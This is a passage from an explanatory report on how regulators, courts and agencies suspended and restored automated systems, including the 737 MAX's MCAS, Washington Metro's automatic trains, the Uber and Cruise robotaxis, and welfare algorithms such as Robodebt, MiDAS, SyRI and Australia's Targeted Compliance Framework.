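China grounded its 737 MAX fleet the next day, and the FAA followed on 13 March. The FAA said it acted once satellite tracking data and wreckage from the site suggested a link with the Lion Air crash. It had known about the fault for four months and had considered it serious enough for an emergency directive, but it grounded the aircraft only after a second accident that resembled the first.

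The FAA cleared the aircraft to return on 18 November 2020, after 20 months. Other countries made their own decisions, and Chinese airlines resumed passenger flights only in January 2023. The grounding lasted more than twice as long in China as in the United States, which suggests that the length of a suspension depends on more than repair time.

### The limits on the new MCAS

Boeing's redesign put four main limits on MCAS.

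| | Original MCAS | MCAS from November 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | One high reading could activate it | It compares both sensors and does not activate if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees |
| Repetition | It could act again five seconds after the pilot released the trim switch | It acts once, then not again until the angle of attack has fallen well below the threshold |
| Total movement | Up to 2.5 degrees each time, with no limit on the total | No more than 2.5 degrees per event, and never past the point where the elevator alone can control the nose |
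| Faulty computer commands | Pilots had to notice and respond in time | A monitor across the two flight control computers detects the commands and shuts them down |

The monitor guards against a failure inside a flight control computer that Boeing and the FAA identified while reviewing MCAS. The failure was extremely unlikely and had not caused either crash, but it could also move the stabilizer and would require a quick response from the pilots. The FAA wanted safe flight not to depend on how fast a crew reacted to any foreseeable stabilizer failure. It also required simulator training, and a warning on every aircraft when the two sensors disagree. Boeing had intended the warning to be standard, but it worked only for airlines that bought an optional display.

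A change to MCAS narrowed its authority, rather than just repairing it, if it reduced what the system could do when nothing was broken. By that test, the comparison of two sensors looks like a repair. When both sensors are working, MCAS activates at the same angles as before, and the FAA says pilots should notice no difference in a normal activation.

The limits on repetition and total movement restrict MCAS even when both sensors are correct. In a real near-stall, the original system could act again after a pilot used the trim switches, but the new one can only use what remains of its single allowance. The redesign therefore narrowed the system's authority as well as repairing a fault.

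The redesign of MCAS reduced the system's authority as well as fixing an error in its software. In 2018 MCAS could move the stabilizer beyond the pilots' control, and by late 2020 it no longer could. The best argument for calling the redesign only a repair is that Boeing never wanted MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly, but a system's authority doesn't depend on what its designers intended. MCAS kept the larger 2.5-degree movement from 2016, so it still has more authority than in Boeing's first design.

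Boeing could not remove or shut down MCAS unless it changed the aircraft itself or the FAA changed its rules on how the control column must feel. The 737 MAX would not meet those rules without MCAS or something comparable, and Boeing did not propose an alternative.

The FAA's *Technical Advisory Board on the Design Change to the B737 MAX* (2020) found the new design safe and compliant. The board's members had no part in the original certification, and some came from NASA and other agencies outside the FAA, but the FAA chose them to check its own decision. Four of the board's eight longer-term recommendations were still open when the aircraft returned to service, including one about the priority of the cockpit warning for conflicting airspeeds.

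### Washington turns off automatic driving

Washington's Metro suspended automatic train operation for far longer, even though investigators mainly blamed a different part of the equipment. Metro had used automatic operation since it opened in 1976, always with an operator in the cab. The system accelerates the train, brakes it and stops it at platforms. It takes its speed commands from a separate system, automatic train protection, which detects trains through electrical circuits in the track and keeps them apart.

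On 22 June 2009, a Washington Metrorail Red Line train hit the back of a stopped train near Fort Totten station. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010) reported that nine people died, including the operator of the moving train, and 52 were taken to hospital. The track circuit under the stopped train had registered the track as empty. Railway Age's *WMATA Restores ATO to All Lines* quotes the investigators' finding that the system then commanded the approaching train to travel at 55 miles an hour, and was still doing so when the trains collided.

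The NTSB identified the failure of the track-circuit modules as a probable cause. It also blamed the Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority (WMATA), which runs Metro, because WMATA had developed a circuit test after near-collisions in 2005 but had not used it across the network.

Metro switched all its trains to manual driving after the crash. NBC Washington later fairly summarized the cause as a track defect rather than automatic operation, but automatic operation did carry out the false command. An operator driving by hand would have received the same 55-mile-an-hour signal but might have seen the stopped train and braked sooner. Manual driving was therefore a sensible precaution while Metro checked thousands of circuits, although it did not repair them. Keeping it for 15 years is harder to justify.

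### Attempts to return before 2024

Metro had expected to return to automatic driving much sooner. In September 2014 its general manager, Richard Sarles, announced that computers would drive about six off-peak Red Line trains a day from October and every Red Line train by the following March, according to METRO Magazine's *D.C. Metro bringing back computer-driven trains 5 years after fatal crash* (2014). Mass Transit's *Metro to Return Red Line to ATO Operation* (2015) later reported that automatic driving would resume on 13 April 2015, at first only on eight-car trains.

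Later accounts leave out the 2015 return to automatic operation. Tuss's *No Timetable to Return to Automated Operation 10 Years After Metro Crash* said that people had driven the trains since 2009, and NBC Washington described the December 2024 restart as the first automatic running on the Red Line in 15 years. Perhaps the 2015 return was so limited, or ended so quietly, that reporters forgot it. A researcher who relied on these accounts would count one long suspension, but the history may be better described as two suspensions separated by a partial reinstatement.

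Under a later general manager, Paul Wiedefeld, Metro also let Red Line train doors open automatically again, but returned to manual operation within days because doors had closed early at least six times, WUSA9 reported. Nobody had died. The failure was visible, it had happened several times in a week, and operators could take over at once, so the reversal caused little disruption beyond a few extra seconds at each station. Automatic doors returned for good in 2023 and 2024.

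Randy Clarke, who now runs Metro, told McMurray (2026), in *Some US transit systems weigh whether to run trains without a human*, that the 2009 crash had "paralyzed" plans for more automation. That may be right, but Metro could also switch to manual driving cheaply because it already paid an operator to sit in every cab. Journeys just became somewhat slower and jerkier. Airlines with a grounded 737 MAX had an expensive aircraft earning nothing. This financial difference probably explains much of why the MAX was grounded for 20 months while Metro suspended automatic driving for 15 years, though Metro also had to replace old signals and deal with several other safety crises.

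### The return, line by line

The Washington Metrorail Safety Commission, an independent body set up after the crash, had to approve each line before automatic driving could resume on it. It approved the Red Line on 9 December 2024, and automatic driving resumed there on 15 December.

Red Line trains soon began missing their stopping points. A station overrun happens when a train passes the marker at the end of the platform and can't serve the station properly. The Washington Metrorail Safety Commission's *Automatic Train Operation (ATO) Training Verification Inspection* (2025) reports 133 overruns on the line by 28 January, 119 of them in automatic mode. Other trains stopped short or entered stations faster than the 42 mph limit.

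By early April there had been 217 overruns in automatic mode and 21 in manual mode, according to the Washington Metrorail Safety Commission's April *Minutes* (2025). The commission refused to let any other line run automatically until Metro had dealt with the hazard. Its main worry was that a train might hit someone working on the track beyond the platform. Passengers might also be unable to leave through every door in an emergency.

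The comparison of 217 with 21 is less damning than it looks because it doesn't account for how many stops trains made in each mode. A better comparison is with 2023, when people drove every train. WTOP's *A warning for Metro about expanding automated train service* reported 144 overruns across all lines that year. The Red Line alone had passed that number in under four months.

WMATA's *ATO Update* (2025) reported that trains had stopped at the marker in 99.98% of 1,158,288 automatic stops through 3 June, which implies roughly 230 misses and is consistent with the commission's count. Metro and the commission broadly agreed on how often trains overran but disagreed about how much it mattered. WTOP's *Metro gets approval to expand automation to Green and Yellow Lines* (2025) reported that Clarke told his board overruns were a matter of reliability and "not a safety issue".

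Metro's history supports the commission. In January 1996, during a snowstorm, an automatically driven train overran the platform at Shady Grove station and hit a parked train, killing the moving train's operator. The commission pointed out in April 2025 that Metro's forecast of about 360 automatic overruns a year was similar to the level in 1996, when federal experts called for a study of their causes. Most overruns hurt nobody, but even if they happen at only a very small share of a million stops, one of them can be fatal.

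Overruns fell at first. WMATA's *Automatic Train Operations Update* recorded 84 on the Red Line in the first month of automatic driving, 69 in the second, 46 in the third, and 13 in the three weeks to 5 April. Clarke then reported 30 for all of April. That is a higher rate than 13 in three weeks, but his total may have included trains that people were driving.

Operators caused some of the overruns by pressing a button that cancels the automatic stop, or by using another stop button at the wrong moment. At Judiciary Square, 7000-series trains picked up false signals about their position. Metro changed its training, started disabling the cancel button and worked with the manufacturer on the false signals. According to the Washington Metrorail Safety Commission's *Minutes* (2025) for May, the commission asked for a detailed analysis of the overruns, protection for track workers and checks on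 whether staff were following the rules.

The Washington Metrorail Safety Commission approved automatic operation on the Green and Yellow lines on 20 May and on the Blue, Orange and Silver lines on 12 June, and Metro's whole network was running automatically again by the middle of that month. According to the Commission's *7K Railcar Software 6.2 Observation Run Inspection* (2025), the June approval came with six conditions, including further work on overruns. The Commission had delayed the expansion for about six weeks, then allowed it before the problem was solved.

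### What Metro's trains may do now

Automatic trains still have limited authority. An operator rides in every cab, watches the track and takes over in bad weather, near track work, and when trains in both directions share one track. On the second day of the 2024 return to automatic driving, rain limited it to underground trains. Operators appear to follow these rules. The Washington Metrorail Safety Commission's *Single Tracking Automatic Train Operation Inspection* (2025) checked a 39-minute period of shared track and found that all five trains had switched to manual mode first, although five is a small sample.

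Overruns have continued. The Green and Yellow lines started with fewer than the Red Line had, but the number rose again when the last three lines joined, according to the Washington Metrorail Safety Commission's *Annual Report on WMSC Operations and the Safety of the WMATA Rail* (2026). In March 2026 the commission still considered overruns a significant safety concern.

The long suspension seems to have made the return to automatic driving harder. The 7000-series trains entered service in 2015, six years into the suspension. The Washington Metrorail Safety Commission's *Minutes* (2026) explain that these trains had run little under automatic control before the full restart, so engineers had to learn how they behaved with passengers on board. Operators also had to relearn how to supervise a machine. A system's surroundings keep changing while it is off, so it may be partly untested when it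 returns, even if its basic design has not changed.

Metro nevertheless plans to give automation more control than it had before the crash. In April 2026 its board backed a plan costing nearly $1 billion that could let Red Line trains run with nobody in the cab as early as 2033, McMurray reports. The plan includes platform barriers, which WTOP's *Metro plans to add platform doors, barriers to Red Line* (2026) links to repeated problems with people climbing down onto the tracks. With barriers in place, operators would also no longer need to watch for people on the track.

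John Samuelsen, president of the Transport Workers Union, objects that passengers on a train without staff would have to evacuate themselves beside an electrified rail. His members' jobs are at stake, but the danger is real. Clarke says workers would still respond to emergencies. The project director of Honolulu's driverless Skyline told McMurray that automation had caused no crash or injury there in three years. Skyline is a new, elevated line designed for driverless trains, so its record is weak evidence of how well a 50-year-old underground railway could be converted.

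### Uber and Cruise

David King, a planning researcher at Arizona State University, told McMurray that people tolerate failures from private industry that they won't accept from government. He gave this as one reason the Fort Totten crash set automation back so far. But two private developers of self-driving cars each suspended their cars within weeks of a single serious accident, and neither runs its own robotaxi fleet today.

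Uber, the ride-hailing company, was testing self-driving cars on public roads in four North American cities when one killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. She was pushing a bicycle across a wide road at night. The NTSB's 2019 report found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the category changed, it discarded its record of her earlier movements, so it never predicted that she would cross the car's path. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

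The software recognized the danger 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking hard, so that false alarms wouldn't cause sudden stops. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during automatic driving. Like the pilots of the 737 MAX, the employee behind the wheel was the last safeguard, and the design gave her very little time to act. According to investigators, she was looking at her phone.

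Uber suspended testing in all four cities at once, and Arizona's governor barred it from testing in the state eight days after the crash. In May 2018 it closed its Arizona operation. It resumed automatic driving in Pittsburgh that December, nine months after the death, under tighter limits, with two employees in each car, a maximum speed of 25 miles an hour and no driving at night. It also removed the one-second delay and left the factory-fitted braking on.

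Uber sold its self-driving unit to Aurora, another developer, in a deal announced in December 2020. The crash had delayed Uber's program and damaged its reputation, but testing had resumed two years earlier. By 2020 the pandemic had badly hurt Uber's main business and the company was shedding expensive projects, so money is at least as plausible a reason for the sale as safety. Uber has since arranged for customers in several cities to hail driverless cars operated by other companies, including Waymo. Zillow similarly stopped buying homes and began sending sellers to Opendoor.

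Cruise, owned mainly by General Motors (GM), had gone further than Uber and was carrying paying passengers in San Francisco with nobody at the wheel. On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman there and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car struck her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

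California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying the cars were unsafe and Cruise had misrepresented information about them. Officials said the company had not shown them footage of the dragging at their first meeting, while Cruise maintained it had played them the full video. On 26 October, Cruise stopped driverless operation in every city.

Cruise quickly repaired the software, recalling all 950 of its cars in November for an update that would keep them stationary after a similar collision. But the update couldn't resolve whether officials could trust what the company told them. Cruise later admitted in a settlement with federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report about the crash. The suspension was therefore a response both to the injury and to how Cruise had reported it. Waymo, whose driverless cars used the same streets,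 kept its permits, so regulators had evidently not turned against the technology as a whole.

Cruise's chief executive resigned in November 2023, and the company cut about a quarter of its staff the next month. In 2024 it put cars back on the road in Phoenix, first driven by people and then by software with a person ready to take over. It never resumed driverless rides for the public. In December 2024 GM stopped funding the robotaxi business, in which it had invested more than $10 billion, citing the time and money needed to expand in an increasingly competitive market. GM moved the technical work to its driver-assistance systems, including Super Cruise, which steers the car on mapped roads while the driver watches the road.

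## Welfare and fraud systems stopped by courts and inquiries

No regulator can suspend a welfare system the way the FAA grounded the 737 MAX. When software wrongly accuses people of fraud or cuts their care, the agency that runs the software usually receives the first complaints, and the people harmed often can't afford a lawyer. Several governments kept such systems running for years after their own lawyers, tribunals or watchdogs warned them.

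### How Robodebt turned uneven wages into debts

Centrelink, the Australian government's benefits office, ran the Robodebt scheme. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry, traces it to a 2015 budget measure for recovering supposed benefit overpayments from as far back as the 2010–11 financial year.

Unemployment benefits in Australia depend on fortnightly earnings. Recipients reported these each fortnight, but the tax office mostly held annual totals. Robodebt's software compared the two records and sent recipients requests to explain any mismatch. If a recipient didn't reply, or could no longer find payslips from years earlier, the software spread the annual total evenly over 26 fortnights and recalculated the benefit.

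Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses her job, and claims benefits for the other half. In a simplified version of the rules, she gets A$550 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100. She reports her income correctly.

| | What happened | What averaging assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Fortnights 1 to 13 | Wages of A$2,000, no benefit | Wages of A$1,000, no benefit |
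| Fortnights 14 to 26 | No wages, benefit of A$550 | Wages of A$1,000, so a benefit of only A$100 |
| Total wages | A$26,000 | A$26,000 |
| Overpayment | Nothing | A$450 × 13 = A$5,850 |

She owes nothing, but the scheme bills her for A$5,850 of the A$7,150 she received. Averaging works for people who earn the same amount all year but fails for casual and seasonal workers, who are among the most likely to need benefits for only part of a year.

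Centrelink staff had sometimes used averages before 2015, as ministers pointed out in the scheme's defence. But staff had generally asked employers for records, which limited them to about 20,000 reviews a year. At its peak, the automated scheme could send that many letters in a week because it left recipients to find the evidence.

### Five years of warnings about Robodebt

Government lawyers advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that the law did not allow averaging of this kind. Newspapers reported many complaints in early 2017. That March, Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears benefit appeals, ruled that an averaged figure could not prove a debt. The department did not appeal or change the scheme. The tribunal didn't publish such rulings, so a ruling against the department affected only one person's debt and left the others in place.

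Victoria Legal Aid, a publicly funded legal service, brought two test cases in the Federal Court in 2019. In the first, the department cancelled the client's debt, leaving little for the judge to decide. In the second, brought by Deanna Amato, the government conceded in November that her debt was invalid, about a week after it stopped raising debts from income averages alone. The court never decided a contested case, but a ruling on the legal point would have applied to every averaged debt.

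Sources disagree about when Robodebt ended. Mortgage Business dates it from July 2015 to November 2019, while the Prime Minister of Australia's statement, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, gives 2020 as the end. The government stopped creating new debts under the scheme in 2019, but it was the next year that it reduced to zero all existing debts based wholly or partly on averaging, according to APRA (2024), Australia's financial regulator. The prime minister also accuses the previous government, a political opponent, of ignoring concerns for almost five years, and the dates support the accusation.

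The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) delivered its report and 57 recommendations more than three years after Robodebt had ended. It came too late to stop the scheme, but it affected how much the government paid. Under the first class-action settlement, agreed in 2020, the government returned A$751 million and added A$112 million in interest, according to The Conversation. The Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement* explains that the A$112 million also had to cover legal costs. People mostly got back their own money with interest, and received little compensation for the harm the debts had caused them.

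The lawyers appealed against the first settlement in September 2024, after the commission's evidence about what officials had known gave them grounds for new claims. A year later the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation. SBS's *Government to pay further $475m to robodebt victims in class action settlement* put the total package at A$548.5 million, including up to A$60 million for administration and A$13.5 million for legal costs. The Federal Court approved it in June 2026. SBS reported that the judge thanked two mothers whose sons had died by suicide after receiving Robodebt notices.

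The Royal Commission calculated that Robodebt also lost money, saving about A$406 million but costing about A$971 million to build, run and wind back. The New Daily (2026) puts the cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. Much of that is probably money the government was never entitled to, because the total is close to the sum of the two settlements and the A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts that Mortgage Business reports.

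### MiDAS found fraud without asking a person

Michigan's unemployment agency had more reason than most to automate. It paid out so much in the recession after the 2008 financial crisis that it owed the federal government US$3.8 billion in 2010 (University of Michigan, 2024). An audit attributed US$260 million in losses to the agency's mistakes and to fraud it had failed to detect (Michigan Public, 2011). In October 2013 the agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, and cut hundreds of jobs.

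MiDAS compared workers' claims with employers' records. Like Robodebt, it could spread earnings evenly over a period, in this case a quarter. A worker laid off mid-quarter could appear to have hidden wages in the weeks after the job ended. MiDAS then sent a questionnaire that asked, among other things, whether the worker had meant to deceive the agency. Many questionnaires went to online accounts that people no longer checked. If no answer came within about ten days, MiDAS recorded fraud. The worker then had to repay the benefits plus a penalty of up to four times that amount, and the agency could take the money from wages and tax refunds.

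Robodebt's software labeled people as overpaid, while MiDAS also labeled people as having lied. Neither a mismatch between two records nor an unread message shows whether someone intended to deceive.

The agency let MiDAS decide cases without human backup from 1 October 2013 to 7 August 2015, according to Government Technology. Legal clinics and claimants objected, and a group of them sued in federal court in April 2015. That August, Michigan Public (2015) reported that state officials were still defending MiDAS for saving money, speeding up claims and detecting fraud. The agency ended fully automated fraud findings the same month. It did so less than two years after the launch, which was quick compared with the other cases, but the penalties were large enough to bankrupt people in that time.

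Published error rates for MiDAS differ. Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) gives 92%, because only 8% of appeals ended with fraud confirmed. People with a good case are more likely to appeal, so this figure doesn't measure how often MiDAS was wrong overall. The well-known 93% is better evidence because it comes from the state's own check of about 22,000 findings made without staff. But Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) shows that the system had flagged 53,633 cases and the state had checked only some of them.

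The agency finished its review in 2017 and found that 85% of 40,195 fully automated fraud findings were wrong, as were 44% of another 22,589 in which staff had some part. Overall, about 70% were wrong. The cases that reached staff may have differed from the rest, so the comparison doesn't measure exactly how much human involvement helped. But with 44% of those findings still wrong, involving staff had not solved the problem.

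Michigan kept MiDAS but restored human approval. State law now bars the agency from finding fraud solely because a computer flagged a discrepancy, and an employee has to examine the facts first. Michigan Capitol Confidential reported that the agency closed nearly all of 300,000 fraud referrals between 2020 and 2022 after a manual review. Bridge Michigan's *Michigan changed unemployment rules. Now 648,000 may have to repay benefits* (2021) reports that a critic told lawmakers MiDAS was still the biggest barrier to getting benefits.

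Michigan refunded about US$21 million after its reviews. In 2022 it agreed to a separate US$20 million settlement for people whose money it had seized. According to the University of Michigan, they had waited nearly nine years.

### SyRI and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In February 2020, a Dutch court stopped SyRI, a fraud-detection system that several agencies shared. SyRI played no part in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal of the same period, though accounts of automated welfare often merge the two cases. In that scandal, the tax authority wrongly demanded money from tens of thousands of parents, which brought down the government in January 2021.

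SyRI, short for System Risk Indication, combined records on matters such as work, benefits, taxes, housing and debts. An agency or city would propose a project, usually in a poor neighbourhood. A data bureau replaced people's names with codes and ran the records through a risk model. A government inspectorate then examined the matches and named the people it considered worth investigating. SyRI influenced whom the authorities investigated but could not stop a benefit, so it had the least authority of the systems discussed here.

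The Dutch data protection authority criticized the plan for SyRI in 2014, before it became law. Civil-rights groups, a trade union federation and two well-known writers sued in 2018. The state argued that welfare fraud undermines public support for benefits, that SyRI only produced leads, and that publishing the risk model would help fraudsters avoid detection. In 2019 the newspaper *de Volkskrant* reported that SyRI had not yet exposed any fraudsters, which weakened the argument about public support.

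The District Court of The Hague accepted that the state may use new technology against fraud, but held that the SyRI legislation violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights because outsiders could not check how the model worked or whether it discriminated. The court did not need to find that SyRI had wrongly flagged anyone for fraud. The government did not appeal, and SyRI shut down. No refunds were due because the system had not taken money from anyone.

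In the childcare case, parents received an allowance towards the cost of daycare and had to pay part of the bill. From 2013 the tax authority used a self-learning model to score applications for risk of error, and sent the highest-scoring ones to staff for checking. Until 2018 the model treated non-Dutch nationality as a sign of risk. Staff could see that an application had scored high but not why.

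The largest debts arose because the tax authority read the law harshly. If a parent had received €10,000 and could not prove they had paid €200 of their own share, the authority could demand the full €10,000. Staff also stopped payments to whole groups of parents because they suspected the parents' daycare agency. Software helped choose the families, but officials and the law made the consequences ruinous. Switching off the model would have changed who received the demands without reducing the amounts.

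The country's highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing rule for years and abandoned it only in October 2019. By then, the national ombudsman had condemned the tax authority's treatment of more than 200 families in August 2017, and a lawyer inside the authority had warned that same year that it was acting wrongly. Two members of parliament and a few journalists kept raising the issue. The tax authority stopped using the risk model in 2020, and in December a parliamentary inquiry published its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*. The cabinet resigned the next month.

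The government promised at least €30,000 to each wronged parent and has since recognized more than 40,000 of them. It also promised to assess each family's full losses, so many parents have waited years for officials to work through their files. The government remains interested in combining records, and in 2024 the Dutch senate approved a broader law on data sharing between authorities, which opponents call "Super SyRI".

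### Home care in Arkansas and Idaho

Medicaid, the US public health programme for people with low incomes, pays for carers who help disabled people live at home. Until 2016, nurses in Arkansas assessed each person and used their judgment to set the hours of care. The state then had the nurses enter answers to more than 200 questions into software, which sorted people into groups with fixed weekly hours. Nurses could no longer change the result. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, went from 56 hours of help a week to 32.

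Arkansas argued that nurses were inconsistent and that a formula would treat similar people alike. That is a reasonable aim, since people's care shouldn't depend on which nurse visits them, but the formula also applied its mistakes consistently. Legal Aid of Arkansas, which represented people who had lost hours of care, found that a contractor's version of the software mishandled diabetes and cerebral palsy. Because an amputee's foot was missing, an assessor had also recorded that the person had no foot problems.

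A state judge struck down the system in May 2018, a little over two years after it began, because officials had not properly told the public about the change or invited comments before adopting it. The ruling did not depend on the coding errors, so Arkansas was free to adopt another formula by the correct procedure. In 2019 it introduced a new assessment, run by a private contractor, with standard times for each care task. The nurses did not get their old discretion back.

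Idaho's system set yearly budgets for adults with developmental disabilities. Many budgets fell sharply in 2011. When people asked why, the state called its formula a trade secret. The American Civil Liberties Union of Idaho sued in January 2012, and a judge made the state disclose the formula. Experts found that the state had built it from a small and faulty set of past records after discarding about two-thirds of the data. An early court order restored the budgets that had fallen.

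In March 2016 a federal judge ruled that Idaho's budget formula was too unreliable, and its explanations too poor, to satisfy the constitutional right to due process. In a settlement, the state agreed to keep budgets at the earlier levels while it developed a better method, which took years longer than planned. The court examined the formula's accuracy directly, but only because the plaintiffs had forced the state to disclose the formula and had paid experts to study it.

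Neither state could fully undo the harm. A government can return seized money with interest, but it can't go back and give Dobbs the help she needed to get out of bed in 2016.

### The Targeted Compliance Framework after Robodebt

Australia introduced the Targeted Compliance Framework (TCF) in July 2018, while Robodebt was still running. It penalizes people on benefits who miss appointments, fail to apply for enough jobs or break similar rules. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) sets the policy and Services Australia, which runs Centrelink, carries it out. Penalties grow with repeated failures, from losing a week's payment to losing the benefit altogether and waiting four weeks to get it back. This last penalty usually comes with the eighth failure, according to DEWR's *Payment cancellation decisions for persistent mutual obligation failures*.

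In each of these cancellations, a Services Australia officer considered whether the jobseeker had a reasonable excuse and, if not, recorded the failure. The software then cancelled the payment. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) describes how this became unlawful in April 2022, after Parliament changed the law so that the government "may" cancel a payment rather than "must". The officer now also had to consider whether cancellation was the right response for that person, but the software cancelled the payment before anyone could do so.

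Neither agency changed its procedures. DEWR's policy staff thought its lawyers knew that the cancellations were automatic, and the lawyers thought the policy staff understood what the new wording required. According to DEWR, 964 people lost their payments a total of 985 times before the cancellations stopped.

Outside lawyers noticed the problem in September 2023, while advising DEWR on another matter. Draft legal advice followed in March 2024, and the department's secretary, its most senior official, paused these cancellations on 4 July 2024. The Commonwealth Ombudsman judged the delay of almost ten months unacceptable and concluded that DEWR had left jobseekers to bear the risk. The delay was much shorter than Robodebt's five years, but it began two months after the Royal Commission published its report.

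DEWR did not announce the pause at the time, but disclosed it in a release of quarterly data in November. By late that month, the Australian Council of Social Service (ACOSS), a welfare body, was demanding answers from the minister. ACOSS (2024) estimated that up to 1,000 people had lost payments. According to the Ombudsman, the system automatically cancelled the payments of another 45 people after the secretary had decided on the pause.

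Another kind of cancellation affected far more people. If DEWR's system puts a payment on hold, the recipient loses the benefit unless they get back in touch within four weeks. Since December 2020 the software had counted the four weeks from the wrong date, giving people two days too few. DEWR's *Payment cancellation decisions for not meeting a ‘reconnection requirement’ within 4 weeks* says that staff discovered this while changing the system in September 2024, and the department paused these cancellations too. *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations* (Antipoverty Centre, 2026) counts more than 80,000 such cancellations in one year before the pause. The centre campaigns against the penalties, but DEWR has not published a figure that contradicts its count.

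DEWR paused three more powers to cut or cancel payments in March and July 2025. By then it had been repairing the TCF for years, and one set of corrections in 2023 had caused a new error that wrongly penalized 73 people. The consulting firm Deloitte concluded in June 2025 that nobody could vouch for the decisions of the system in its existing form. Deloitte later had to correct footnotes and references in its report, but DEWR continued to act on the findings, which agreed with the Ombudsman's.

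### What has returned since the pause

The system regained two powers on 26 October 2026, according to Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR). It can cancel the benefits of people who don't get back in touch within four weeks, and hold the payments of people who refuse suitable work. Before restoring these powers, the department lifted all existing holds, cleared jobseekers' recorded failures, corrected the dates and rewrote its notices.

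Before a hold begins for refusing work, an employment-services provider must now declare that the refusal happened. DEWR lists no similar check by a person before the four-week cancellations. The Antipoverty Centre (2026), in *Today harsh Centrelink penalties return*, objects that these cancellations again happen without human oversight. If so, cancellation without human oversight has persisted through a suspension, a repair and a full reinstatement.

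Cancellations for repeated failures remain paused and will return in a different form. In *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), DEWR promises that a person will consider each jobseeker's circumstances, including the risk of homelessness or family violence, before reducing or cancelling a payment for such failures. Simon Duggan, DEWR's current secretary, writes in *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration* that he expects this in the first quarter of 2027. According to The Point (2026), the government set aside A$44 million for the repairs and safeguards in late 2025, most of it for human decision-makers.

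The number of cases may help explain the difference, although DEWR's stated test is whether the law requires a human decision. The 985 unlawful cancellations took place over 27 months, or about 36 a month. At half an hour each, an officer could consider a month's cases in 18 hours. At the same rate, 80,000 cases a year would take 40,000 hours, or about 25 full-time officers, which is a modest expense for a national benefits system.

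DEWR also defends the four-week cancellations by arguing that many did no harm. Its *Secretary statement on progress under the Targeted Compliance Framework Integrity Assurance program* cites earlier data in which a large majority of people who had not got back in touch reported having a job three months later. Many probably did stop replying because they had found work. But someone who found a job in the third month may have had no income in the first two, and those who never found one needed the payment most.

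### What the agencies lost and what they reopened

These governments had to stop using a particular method of making decisions, in some cases only temporarily, but none gave up on recovering overpayments, looking for fraud or rationing care.

| System | What the agency gave up | Who decides afterwards | What happened to past decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Debts based on averaged income | Staff, using evidence of actual earnings | The government cancelled the debts and repaid people |
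| MiDAS | Fraud findings without staff | Staff, with MiDAS still running | The agency reviewed its findings and refunded some people |
| SyRI | The whole system | Investigators, without SyRI's leads | No general review |
| Dutch childcare allowance | The risk model and the all-or-nothing rule | Tax staff | Parents apply, and officials assess each family |
| Arkansas home care | The 2016 formula | Assessors and officials under new standards | People kept or regained some hours, but not care already missed |
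| Idaho home care | The budget formula | Officials, starting from earlier budgets | The state restored budgets |
| TCF, repeated failures | Automatic cancellation, since July 2024 | Nobody cancels until human review begins | DEWR reviewed all 985 cancellations |
| TCF, four-week rule | Automatic cancellation, from September 2024 to October 2026 | The software, with corrected dates | People apply for compensation |

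The winning arguments were mostly about legal authority rather than the number of mistakes. Robodebt had no basis in the benefits law, SyRI's model was too secret, Arkansas had skipped a required public consultation, and the TCF ignored a discretion that Parliament had created. Idaho is the clearest exception. Lawyers may prefer such arguments because a legal defect affects every case at once. When a person proves that one debt is wrong, as Robodebt's early challengers did, the agency cancels that debt and can carry on with the rest. But a government can fix a procedural defect and bring back much the same system, as Arkansas did.

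Agencies have also differed in whether they reopen old decisions themselves or leave it to the people affected to apply. DEWR examined every cancellation for repeated failures itself, and by October 2025 it had paid more than A$870,000 to over 600 people, or around A$1,450 each. For the four-week cancellations, it is inviting people to apply and warns that an invitation doesn't guarantee payment. Some people who lost a benefit because they missed a message from the department will presumably miss the invitation too. Cedar News' *50,000 people could get compensation for unlawful Centrelink suspensions* (2026) reports more than 50,000 invitations, a figure that DEWR's own pages don't give.

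## Studies that compare many cancelled systems

The welfare cases have a lot in common, but a few famous scandals are a poor basis for general claims about why organizations take decisions back from machines. Three research teams have instead collected dozens of cases and recorded what came before each cancellation. They disagree about the leading cause, largely because they looked for cases in different places.

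### Sixty-one government systems

In *Automating Public Services*, Redden, Brand and colleagues (2022) listed 61 automated decision systems that governments in Australia, New Zealand, North America and Europe had paused or cancelled. Between February and September 2020 they asked experts for examples and searched news reports, government documents and websites. They also studied 12 cases in depth and interviewed 23 people.

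Governments stopped 31 of the systems after putting them into use, nine after a pilot or test, and three during development. The other 18 entries are preemptive bans or moratoriums, many of them on police use of facial recognition. Stopping a system before anyone has used it isn't a rollback, so probably no more than 40 of the 61 entries count. The researchers note that some of the police forces covered by the bans may already have tried facial recognition through an outside supplier, which would raise the number. Some systems on the list also weren't fully cancelled. Michigan, for example, kept running MiDAS after it restored human approval of fraud findings.

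For each system, the researchers recorded every factor that had influenced the decision to stop.

| Factor | Systems | Share of the 61 |
|---|---|---|
| Government doubts about effectiveness | 31 | 51% |
| Criticism or protest from civil society | 26 | 43% |
| Critical media investigation | 24 | 39% |
| Legal action | 19 | 31% |
| Government concern about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 | 21% |
| Critical government review | 12 | 20% |
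| Political intervention | 8 | 13% |
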